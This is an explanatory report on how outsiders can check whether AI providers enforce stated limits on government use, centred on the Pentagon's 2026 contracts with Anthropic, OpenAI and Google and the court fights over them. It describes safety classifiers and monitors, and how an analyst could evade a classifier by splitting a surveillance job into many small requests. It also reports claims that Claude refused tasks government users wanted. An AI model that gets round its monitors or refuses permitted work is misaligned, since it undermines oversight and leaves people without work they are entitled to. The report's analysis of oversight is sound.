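# How outsiders can verify that AI providers enforce stated limits on government customers

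## What outsiders want to check, and why it is hard

Several AI companies sell their models to governments but state in usage policies, blog posts or published contract excerpts that governments may not use the models for certain purposes. The most common of these limits concern mass surveillance of a country's own people and weapons that select and fire on targets without human control. Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company enforces these limits because much of the use takes place on classified networks, which only people with a security clearance may access or describe. In May 2026, the US Department of Defense announced deals with eight companies to put AI on those networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

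In a hypothetical case, a company forbids the use of its model for mass domestic surveillance, and an intelligence analyst uses that model on a classified network to sort a large file of phone locations that her agency bought from a data broker. A citizen whose phone may be in the file wants to know whether the limit holds. The parts of this case are real. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance among the uses the company rules out. Anthropic has stated that national security agencies use its model, Claude, for intelligence analysis. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant, as The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) recounts.

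Citizens, journalists, researchers, courts, legislators and independent auditors are all outsiders because they are neither the model's provider nor the government customer using it.

### The terms, the enforcement and the use

Outsiders want to answer three questions, and different people hold the evidence for each. The terms question is which limits bind the customer under the contract in force. A general usage policy may not apply to an agency that negotiated its own terms, and a later amendment may have replaced the terms quoted on the company's blog. The enforcement question is whether the provider runs the checks it describes on this customer's deployment and acts on the results. Those checks are usually part of a safety stack, the software around a model that filters, blocks or flags requests and answers. It includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into allowed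 and disallowed kinds. The use question is whether the customer stayed within the limits.

A "yes" to one of these questions does not guarantee a "yes" to the next. Suppose the citizen somehow obtains the signed contract and it bans domestic surveillance. The company may still have switched off the relevant classifier on the classified network, perhaps because it kept blocking legitimate work on foreign targets. Even if the classifier is running and company staff review every flag, the analyst can split her job into hundreds of small requests, each about one phone and none mentioning Americans, and the classifier may pass them all. Nor does an agency's good behavior show that the company enforces the limits, since an agency could comply fully for years on a system with no checks.

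Even published terms have proved hard to interpret. A clause that OpenAI published in March 2026 bars the Pentagon from having the company's model "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentionally" would let the department do more or less as it liked and apologise afterwards. US agencies have long claimed a legal right to incidental collection, or sweeping up Americans' data while targeting foreigners. If the analyst's agency bought its file to find one foreign courier, and the file also holds the movements of ten thousand Americans, a government lawyer could argue that she kept to the clause, while the citizen would think she had broken the limit the company announced. OpenAI also published a companion clause covering commercially acquired personal data, which narrows the gap, but it too applies only to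 "deliberate" tracking.

Even obtaining a contract document may not show an outsider which terms were agreed. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request government records, and asked for final versions only. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one of the files contained a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's model. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then hours later told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says the file was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. That may well be right, but an outsider cannot check it independently.

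### Who can see what

The customer sees the most. The analyst knows what she asked and why, and her agency can keep a query log that records who asked a system for what, when, and for what stated reason. This is the best evidence of how the customer uses the system, but the customer is also the party whose conduct is in doubt.

How much a provider can see depends on where its model runs. OpenAI describes a cloud-only deployment in which it operates the safety stack, updates the classifiers and keeps its own cleared staff "in the loop". It says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic has described nearly the opposite position. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company argued in a federal appeals court filing that it cannot see or shut off its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. Anthropic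 was rebutting a charge that it could interfere with military operations, so it had reason to emphasize its lack of visibility. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said much the same outside court. When Bloomberg News asked him whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). A provider without visibility into its deployed models cannot determine how they are used, let alone tell the public.

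Often a third company stands between the AI provider and the government customer. According to Fortune (2026), Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with the data analytics contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud division, which supplied the secure infrastructure. Palantir is also the main route by which Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. Such an intermediary may hold technical records that the model's developer never receives. It also adds a contract, so an outsider asking about terms may need to read two agreements.

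Some officials outside the using agency's chain of command, such as inspectors general and members of congressional intelligence committees, can also examine its use of AI. But they have to know what to ask for, and they can rarely publish what they find. The public has to rely on announcements, leaks and documents released through lawsuits. The Intercept's suit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract, the government blacked out all of a section headed "System Oversight", which presumably bears on enforcement.

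### Classification, clearance and gag orders

Classification is the formal decision that information must stay secret to protect national security. In the United States, the rules come from the President. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) notes that some lawyers read the case law as giving the President full authority over such information. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows an authorised official to classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe the damage. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, correspond to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage.

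That order covers information "produced by or for" the government, so it can apply to a vendor's own records of how an agency used a model. A contractor's employee who writes something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the agency, which decides whether to classify it. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the whole reveals something new, and that could include even a table of monthly totals. Classification normally lasts ten years and can last twenty-five.

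The same order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. This should protect the citizen in the example, but the order's procedure for challenging a classification is for "authorized holders", people who already have lawful access. An outsider can request release, but has to argue about a document they cannot read.

A security clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with classified material. Besides a background investigation, the executive order *Access to Classified Information* requires a need to know the particular information and a signed nondisclosure agreement. So a cleared engineer at an AI company may be able to satisfy herself that the classifiers work and reassure managers who also have access, but she cannot show the evidence to a newspaper.

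A gag order is a legal order that forbids its recipient to reveal a government demand. It can bind even a company that has no classified business. For example, a court might require an email provider to hand over a suspect's messages and forbid it to tell the suspect. Anthropic promises to notify users when a government asks for their data, except in emergencies or when it believes the law prohibits notice.

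### Demands for data and use by a customer

Gag orders and most of what technology companies publish about governments concern government demands for user data, an older problem than the one in the analyst's case. When the police want to know what a user wrote, they serve the company with a subpoena or a warrant. The company checks the paperwork, hands over data or refuses, and adds the request to its count. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the requests it received for account records rose from 224 in the second half of 2025 to 620 in the first half of 2026, and requests for the content of users' conversations rose from 75 to 146. Apple publishes a similar report on requests from governments and private parties.

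The analyst's query would not appear in any of these figures. Her agency is itself the user, so she made no demand, and the company had no paperwork to check and nothing to count. The other main safeguard in this older practice, notifying the person affected, also fails, because the citizen in the location file has no account with the AI company and the company does not know who he is. The company's incentives also change. A firm can win a user's loyalty by publicly resisting a demand for that user's data, but when the state is the customer, the firm earns money from the use in question and risks losing the contract if it talks about it.

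Some companies publish counts of their enforcement actions. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. This shows that it has an enforcement system of some size, but a citizen can't learn from a single total whether the company has ever flagged, warned or suspended a government agency.

### Five mechanisms

Outsiders have tried five main ways of checking on companies that deal with governments.

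A transparency report is a document in which a provider periodically publishes counts of government demands or of its own enforcement actions. It could in principle help show whether the provider enforces its limits on government customers if it included how often the provider's checks flagged such a customer and what the provider did next, though readers would still have to trust the provider's counts.

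Some companies deal with secrecy orders by publishing a warrant canary, a regularly repeated statement that they have received no secret order. If the statement disappears, readers may infer that one has arrived. An AI provider could similarly state each quarter that it has not relaxed its limits for any government customer, although readers could not tell from a missing statement which limit it had relaxed.

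An audit right is a legal or contractual power to inspect records or systems and report on them. It is the only one of the five that could routinely answer all three questions, provided the auditor has clearance, access to the query log and permission to publish a conclusion. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, drafted by a former Google DeepMind researcher for adoption inside an AI company, calls for a neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, to verify compliance with its rule on the use of force. It would also limit sensitive uses to cloud deployments that the company can monitor and suspend, because a provider cannot monitor a model on an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection.

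Whistleblower channels let an insider report wrongdoing to someone with the power to act, with some protection against reprisal. They can help answer any of the three questions. Senator Ron Wyden told The Intercept that whistleblowers helped him reveal several Pentagon programmes for buying and analysing Americans' data. But these channels work only when somebody sees a breach and dares to report it, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that the limits are being followed. The former Pentagon official who criticised OpenAI's wording also doubted that a one-star general could report a breach without the Defense Secretary reassigning him.

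In remote attestation, a computer's hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, and a distant party can check that statement. This could show that the promised classifier is installed and unaltered, but not what the analyst meant to do with the answers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) extends the idea to weapons, with chips in drones that would verify which constraints the drones' software contains. The paper presents this as speculative, partly because a military might replace the chip in a war.

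### The case against policing by vendors

Many officials reject the premise that a company should check on its government. During the Pentagon's 2026 contract dispute with Anthropic, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told reporters that Congress passes laws, the President signs them and agencies write the rules, and that it is "not democratic" for a company to add its own policies on top, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*. The company's board is also unelected. US law already restricts domestic surveillance by the military, and if the department breaks that law, "that's on us", Michael said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. The objection is also practical, because a vendor that can switch off a system in the middle of an operation has power over soldiers' lives.

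President Trump made this view policy in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI, and requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also prohibits unlawful surveillance. The memorandum does not define "materially modify", so a provider might need the customer's consent before tightening a classifier on a classified network, which would weaken the provider's claim to enforce its own limits.

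Support for accountability through the chain of command extends well beyond this administration. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that experts from both parties have argued for it for years, and that it works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, thinks Congress should set the limits. Rosen agrees that contracts are a poor substitute for law but points out that the law has gaps. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, not a statute.

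Michael's argument is strong on who should set the limits but much weaker as a reason not to verify them. A company that announces a limit is making a factual claim to its employees, its other customers and the voting public, who have an interest in whether the claim is true no matter who should have set the limit. If the law were the only limit, the use question would still arise under the statute instead of the contract, and someone outside the agency would still have to examine the analyst's queries. The memorandum doesn't help citizens with this, because its final section rules out any right that a private person could enforce against the government in court.

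## The Pentagon's 2026 contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract to buy AI services. That wording lets the customer use a model for anything the law allows, and the provider's own limits apply only if the contract restores them. Anthropic refused the wording, and the Pentagon expelled the company from its supply chain. OpenAI accepted it and negotiated extra clauses. According to press reports, Google accepted it with softer language and agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

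Outsiders can be much surer of some of these contracts' terms than of others. The fullest account of Anthropic's terms is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. OpenAI chose which clauses of its contract to publish. Google has not published its contract, so outsiders know its wording from news reports, chiefly The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

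| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (press reports only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms: what the customer may do | Whatever a special usage policy for the Pentagon allows | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Terms: limits | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent control of autonomous weapons where existing rules require a human | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
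| Enforcement | No access to deployed models and no view of the monitoring scores | OpenAI says it runs the safety stack in the cloud, with cleared staff "in the loop" | Google adjusts safety settings and filters at the government's request and has no veto |
| Use | Anthropic cannot see prompts | OpenAI says it can verify compliance itself | Google cannot see queries on air-gapped networks |
| Status | Excluded in March 2026; lawsuits continue | Agreed in February 2026, amended in March | Signed in April 2026 |

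Anthropic had the tightest limits of the three but no way to enforce them on a classified network. OpenAI accepted looser limits but claims far more power to enforce them. Google reportedly has loose limits and little power over how the Pentagon applies them.

### Anthropic's terms and its blind spot

Anthropic's public usage policy does not settle which terms bind a government agency. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an Anthropic help page that was online in December 2025, lets the company tailor its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers if it judges that the tailored restrictions and its safeguards are adequate. The page's example is foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. When selecting agencies, Anthropic considers factors including their willingness to keep talking to it and how much independent and democratic oversight they face. All other restrictions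 still apply, including those on designing weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

That page gave readers only a rough idea of the Pentagon's terms. By January 2026, according to Lin's order, the policy for the contractors that supplied Claude to the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic may see no conflict between permitting a military's offensive operations and banning "malicious" ones, but the public could not learn from the page where it drew that line, which went on record only because of a lawsuit.

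Two restrictions survived every revision: the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) wrote that agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. A contract for "all lawful uses" permits that practice if it is legal, so he thought the wording inadequate. He accepted that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense but thought current models too unreliable to control them.

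The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up all but two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If he refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply it. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon.

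According to the court papers, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in, and users agree to the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for government users, the safeguards are much weaker. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Lin described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, adds that the company cannot run classifiers or other monitoring on the Pentagon's operational systems. It also cannot patch a deployed model like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test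 before anyone uses it.

Anthropic had an interest in saying that it couldn't check the Pentagon's use, but the government had an equally strong interest in proving the opposite. The government's original case relied on Anthropic having backdoor access, yet the government produced no evidence of such access and backed away from the charge. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic had no means of checking how the Pentagon used its technology.

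Anthropic could still influence the model's behavior through training before handing it over. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts, because the agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Such training enforces limits crudely, but outsiders cannot measure how well. Only government users can query Claude Gov, and tests of the public version are a poor guide to its behavior because Anthropic trains Claude Gov to accept sensitive material that the ordinary model may refuse.

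Anthropic's lack of knowledge about how the military used Claude became a public issue after the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior administration official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that an Anthropic executive had asked an executive at Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude, whether the military had used it in the raid. The official took the question as a hint of disapproval. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company had discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. The two accounts conflict, but Anthropic had no record of its own to consult in either one. Amodei had none either when Bloomberg asked him about the school strike in Minab, Iran.

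Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, listed Anthropic's alleged question to Palantir among his reasons for treating the company as a risk, although Amodei had already told the department that he did not object to the use. Lin noted that Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. A provider that cannot see how a customer uses its model can find out only by asking, and other providers may hesitate to ask after this episode.

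### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The clauses it published are narrower than these red lines.

The weapons clause forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The wording on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under the same rules. One of those rules is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the department can rewrite.

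OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later loosening of the rules would not loosen the contract. The excerpts only partly support this. They specify the version of only one rule, the weapons directive of January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, and the surveillance clauses refer to "applicable" laws and directives. An unpublished clause may fix the date for all of these, but readers cannot confirm that from the excerpts.

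The first version of the surveillance terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That wording would still allow monitoring under some constraint, and a government lawyer could argue that data sold openly by a broker is not private. On March 2, OpenAI closed the second gap by adding language that names commercially acquired data. The new language also included the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", which critics read as leaving room for incidental collection.

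Those two words create a separate problem for verification. A query log can show that the analyst in the earlier example searched her file of phone locations and what the search returned, but its only evidence of what she meant to find is the reason she typed in. A limit on outcomes, such as a ban on any report that names an American without a court order, would leave traces that an auditor could check. When the limit depends on intention, the auditor has to judge the analyst's state of mind, largely from her own account of it.

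The new language also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal. The companion clause on deliberate tracking does not open this way, which weakens the argument but does not defeat it.

The easiest limit to check is the one on who may use the system. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, will not use the service without a new agreement. An inspector could check this against a list of user accounts without reading any prompts. On a plain reading, the limit would also exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, which bought Americans' phone location data. But the limit appears in OpenAI's commentary, not in the contract clauses OpenAI quotes, so an outsider cannot tell whether it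 binds the Pentagon. A new agreement allowing the NSA to use the service might also be classified.

### What OpenAI's claim to verify amounts to

OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" compliance with its red lines depends on where the model runs. In a cloud deployment, the model stays on central servers and each request passes through the safety stack, so there is no copy on a laptop or drone beyond the company's reach. In the analyst's case, a classifier would examine her request and could block or flag it, and a cleared employee might then review the flag. OpenAI could terminate the contract if it concluded that the Pentagon had broken it.

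If all this works as described, OpenAI has the evidence that Anthropic lacked. The company's post leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge whether the system works, including whether the cleared staff read prompts or mainly help with engineering, what share of requests they review, what the surveillance classifier looks for, and who decides when the Pentagon disputes a flag. "Independently" here means independently of the Pentagon. OpenAI would be checking on a paying customer, and outsiders would still depend on OpenAI's report.

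In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". His opinion carries limited weight because he was a rival whose own negotiations had just broken down, but he knew better than most people how hard it is to enforce limits on a model's use on a classified network.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its data link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, because a model on a distant server could select targets and send them to it. Protection would then depend on the contract wording, which outsiders can inspect only in part, and on the classifiers, which they cannot inspect at all.

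Outsiders can test little of OpenAI's claim. Journalists can watch for changes to the company's post and compare the clauses on its website with pages that the government releases, except for the blacked-out section on system oversight. They cannot find out whether a classifier is running, and a cleared employee who knew that it was not could legally tell only someone authorized to hear it. The claim also assumes that OpenAI is free to update its classifiers, which President Trump's June memorandum puts in doubt.

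### Google's reported terms and the later signatories

Google confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract to cover classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company said the deal includes API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models. All further details come from press accounts of a contract the public has not seen, and other clauses could change their meaning.

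The Next Web quotes contract language that permits use for "any lawful government purpose". The same language says that Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons and is "not intended for" them, then adds the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contract lawyers usually write "shall not" to create a duty, while "should not" and "not intended for" read more like advice. It is also unclear whether the condition about human oversight applies only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the text would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as a human supervised it. A Google spokesperson's public statement is ambiguous in the same way, because it also puts the condition after both items.

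The reported enforcement terms are weaker still. Axios, citing The Information, which first reported the deal, says Google agreed to adjust its safety settings and content filters at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized his employer's deal, posting that Google "can't veto usage", but outsiders cannot check his reading against the full text. If the reports are accurate, an auditor who confirmed in May that Google's surveillance filter was running could not conclude that it was still running in June, because the government could have asked for a change in between. The auditor would also need a dated record of every request to adjust the settings and of Google's response.

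One day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 of its employees urged it to refuse the work. They argued in a letter that rejecting all classified workloads was the only way to be sure that Google did not contribute to such harms. A blanket refusal is the simplest of the positions to verify, since a company either has a classified contract or does not, although even that fact can be secret. Google did apply a similar limit in February, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

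Elon Musk's xAI has also signed a classified agreement. The Next Web groups it with OpenAI and Google as accepting lawful-use wording but reports no limits that xAI obtained in return. For the eight companies whose deals the Pentagon announced in May, little is public about the terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

### The government's reasons for excluding Anthropic

In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael argued that the Pentagon should treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, and that the department would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party, which might disable the model or change its behavior during an operation. He also objected to Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its statements to the press, and what he called its demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions.

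Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage restrictions. Michael later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders offered to grant exceptions to a red line if the Pentagon called them in real time. The company presumably saw this offer as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as a requirement to phone a vendor in the middle of an emergency.

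Others have made the operational case without the hostility. The senior official who spoke to Axios said the two limits contained considerable gray area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use separately or have Claude unexpectedly block an application. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system the military relies on. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the government's position. These are good reasons to choose another supplier, and Anthropic has never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. The lawsuits concern whether the government could also label the company a security risk.

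### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth used two statutes that define supply chain risk differently. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, more broadly covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic could challenge the first designation in an ordinary federal court, and did so in San Francisco, but Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

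On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalty. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and was relying mainly on a loss of trust. Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before the designation, and on March 4, the day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide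 ban and Hegseth's order that defense contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

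On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that quotes the opinion at length, the majority held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. It said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch did not help Anthropic's case either, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

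The majority also had examples of Claude's built-in restrictions stopping it from doing tasks that government users wanted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority disagreed with Lin on free speech, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

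Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that the next vendor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

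The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the rulings conflict on whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case remained open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. When Lin ruled, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that a government appeal was likely.

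### When the power to enforce counts as a risk

The D.C. Circuit's reading makes it harder for providers to enforce their limits. Anthropic had almost no power over a model once it was deployed. Its remaining influence came through training, and the majority held that this influence, combined with its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, made the company a risk.

OpenAI claims much more power, saying it keeps full discretion over a safety stack that runs while the customer is working. A classifier that blocks the analyst's request denies her the product's function more directly than training does, and if motive is irrelevant, OpenAI's good intentions would be no defense. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's arrangement and has shown no sign of treating it as a threat. The 2018 law also requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably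 available, so the ruling does not make every classifier a supply chain risk. But it leaves providers heavily dependent on the customer's continued goodwill to avoid that label.

A provider that blocks a military user's request now has a reason to keep quiet about it, because the Pentagon could cite the episode as evidence of risk. If the public hears of no enforcement, the customer may have behaved well, but the provider may equally have ignored violations or given up its enforcement tools. A provider that gives up those tools to avoid being labeled a risk ends up in Anthropic's position. It can publish a limit, but it has no checks running on the customer's network and no records of its own, so an auditor can verify only the text of the contract.

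The government's most serious concern is that a model could stop working during an operation. Monitoring does not have to create that risk, because the monitor on Claude Gov scores each prompt but cannot intervene. An auditor with a security clearance could read the scores afterwards without being able to interrupt anyone. A high score would not prove a breach, and an agency that resents questions from a vendor may resent an auditor as well. But the Pentagon's operational objections are mostly to the power to stop a model, which the auditor would not have.

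### Proposals in Congress

A statute could set limits that do not depend on a vendor's bargaining position. According to Axios, Congress was far from passing one as of late April 2026. Advocacy groups hoped to add military AI safeguards to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which committees in both chambers planned to take up that summer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted more transparency about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Such transparency could help the public learn the terms of the contracts, which are now known only from leaks for Google and from excerpts for OpenAI.

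Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, proposed that Congress verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. It also proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that a human operator with less time than that to think would approve the system's decisions without really reviewing them. Five seconds is very little time to decide whether to kill someone, and an operator could let it pass without thinking. But an inspector could check compliance with the rule in a weapon's time-stamped logs, which is not possible with a requirement for "appropriate human oversight".

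## AT&T and Yahoo: secret compliance revealed by insiders

The public knows something about the Pentagon's AI contracts because the companies and the government argued over them publicly. AT&T and Yahoo, by contrast, secretly gave US intelligence agencies access to their users' messages. Outsiders found out because employees came across equipment or software that nobody had explained to them.

Both cases involved government demands for data, not a government customer's use of a product. But both companies said publicly that they protected users' privacy, and neither told users what it had done. If an AI company quietly stopped enforcing a limit on a classified network, its staff would face a similar choice about whether to speak.

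### The splitter at Folsom Street

Mark Klein was an AT&T technician for more than 22 years. In an interview for Frontline's *Mark Klein*, he recalled letting an NSA visitor into his San Francisco office in the summer of 2002 to see a colleague. That autumn he heard that the colleague was working on a new room in another AT&T building, at 611 Folsom Street. When Klein toured the building in January 2003, a workman fitting the lock on the room, Room 641A, quietly told him that none of them could go in. AT&T allowed in only one manager, who had a security clearance, although its union contract said that technicians like Klein should install such equipment.

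In October 2003 AT&T moved Klein to Folsom Street and put him in charge of the internet room on the seventh floor. There he learned how Room 641A, the secret room one floor down, got its data. Internet traffic crosses fiber-optic cable as pulses of laser light, and a splitter divides the light so that two cables carry the same signal. In February 2003, AT&T had installed splitters on 16 of its peering links, the connections over which it exchanges traffic with other networks. One copy of the traffic went on to its destination and the other went to Room 641A. Because the links led to other companies' networks, the copy included messages from people who had never been AT&T customers.

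The splitter did not filter traffic, so any filtering had to happen inside the room. The room's equipment list included a Narus STA 6400 ("Semantic Traffic Analyzer"), which sifts large volumes of data at high speed.

Users of the network could not have detected any of this. Cohn writes in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA’s ‘Big Brother Machine’* that the NSA could study its copy without slowing the traffic or leaving a trace on the public network. Technicians inside the building did notice, because splitting a beam weakens it and routers make errors when the light is too dim. Klein had trouble connecting circuits to the splitter cabinet and asked the cleared manager for help. The manager took him along to get a part from the secret room, where Klein spent about two minutes and saw rows of humming cabinets with ordinary labels. When Klein phoned a technician elsewhere about the fault,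 she told him that splitters in Seattle, San Diego, Los Angeles and San Jose had the same fault.

Klein also kept documents. AT&T had given its technicians wiring instructions for the splitter, and some had left their copies lying around. The papers listed the circuits, the companies at the other end and the dates of the cuts, and showed the cable's route from the splitter to the sixth floor.

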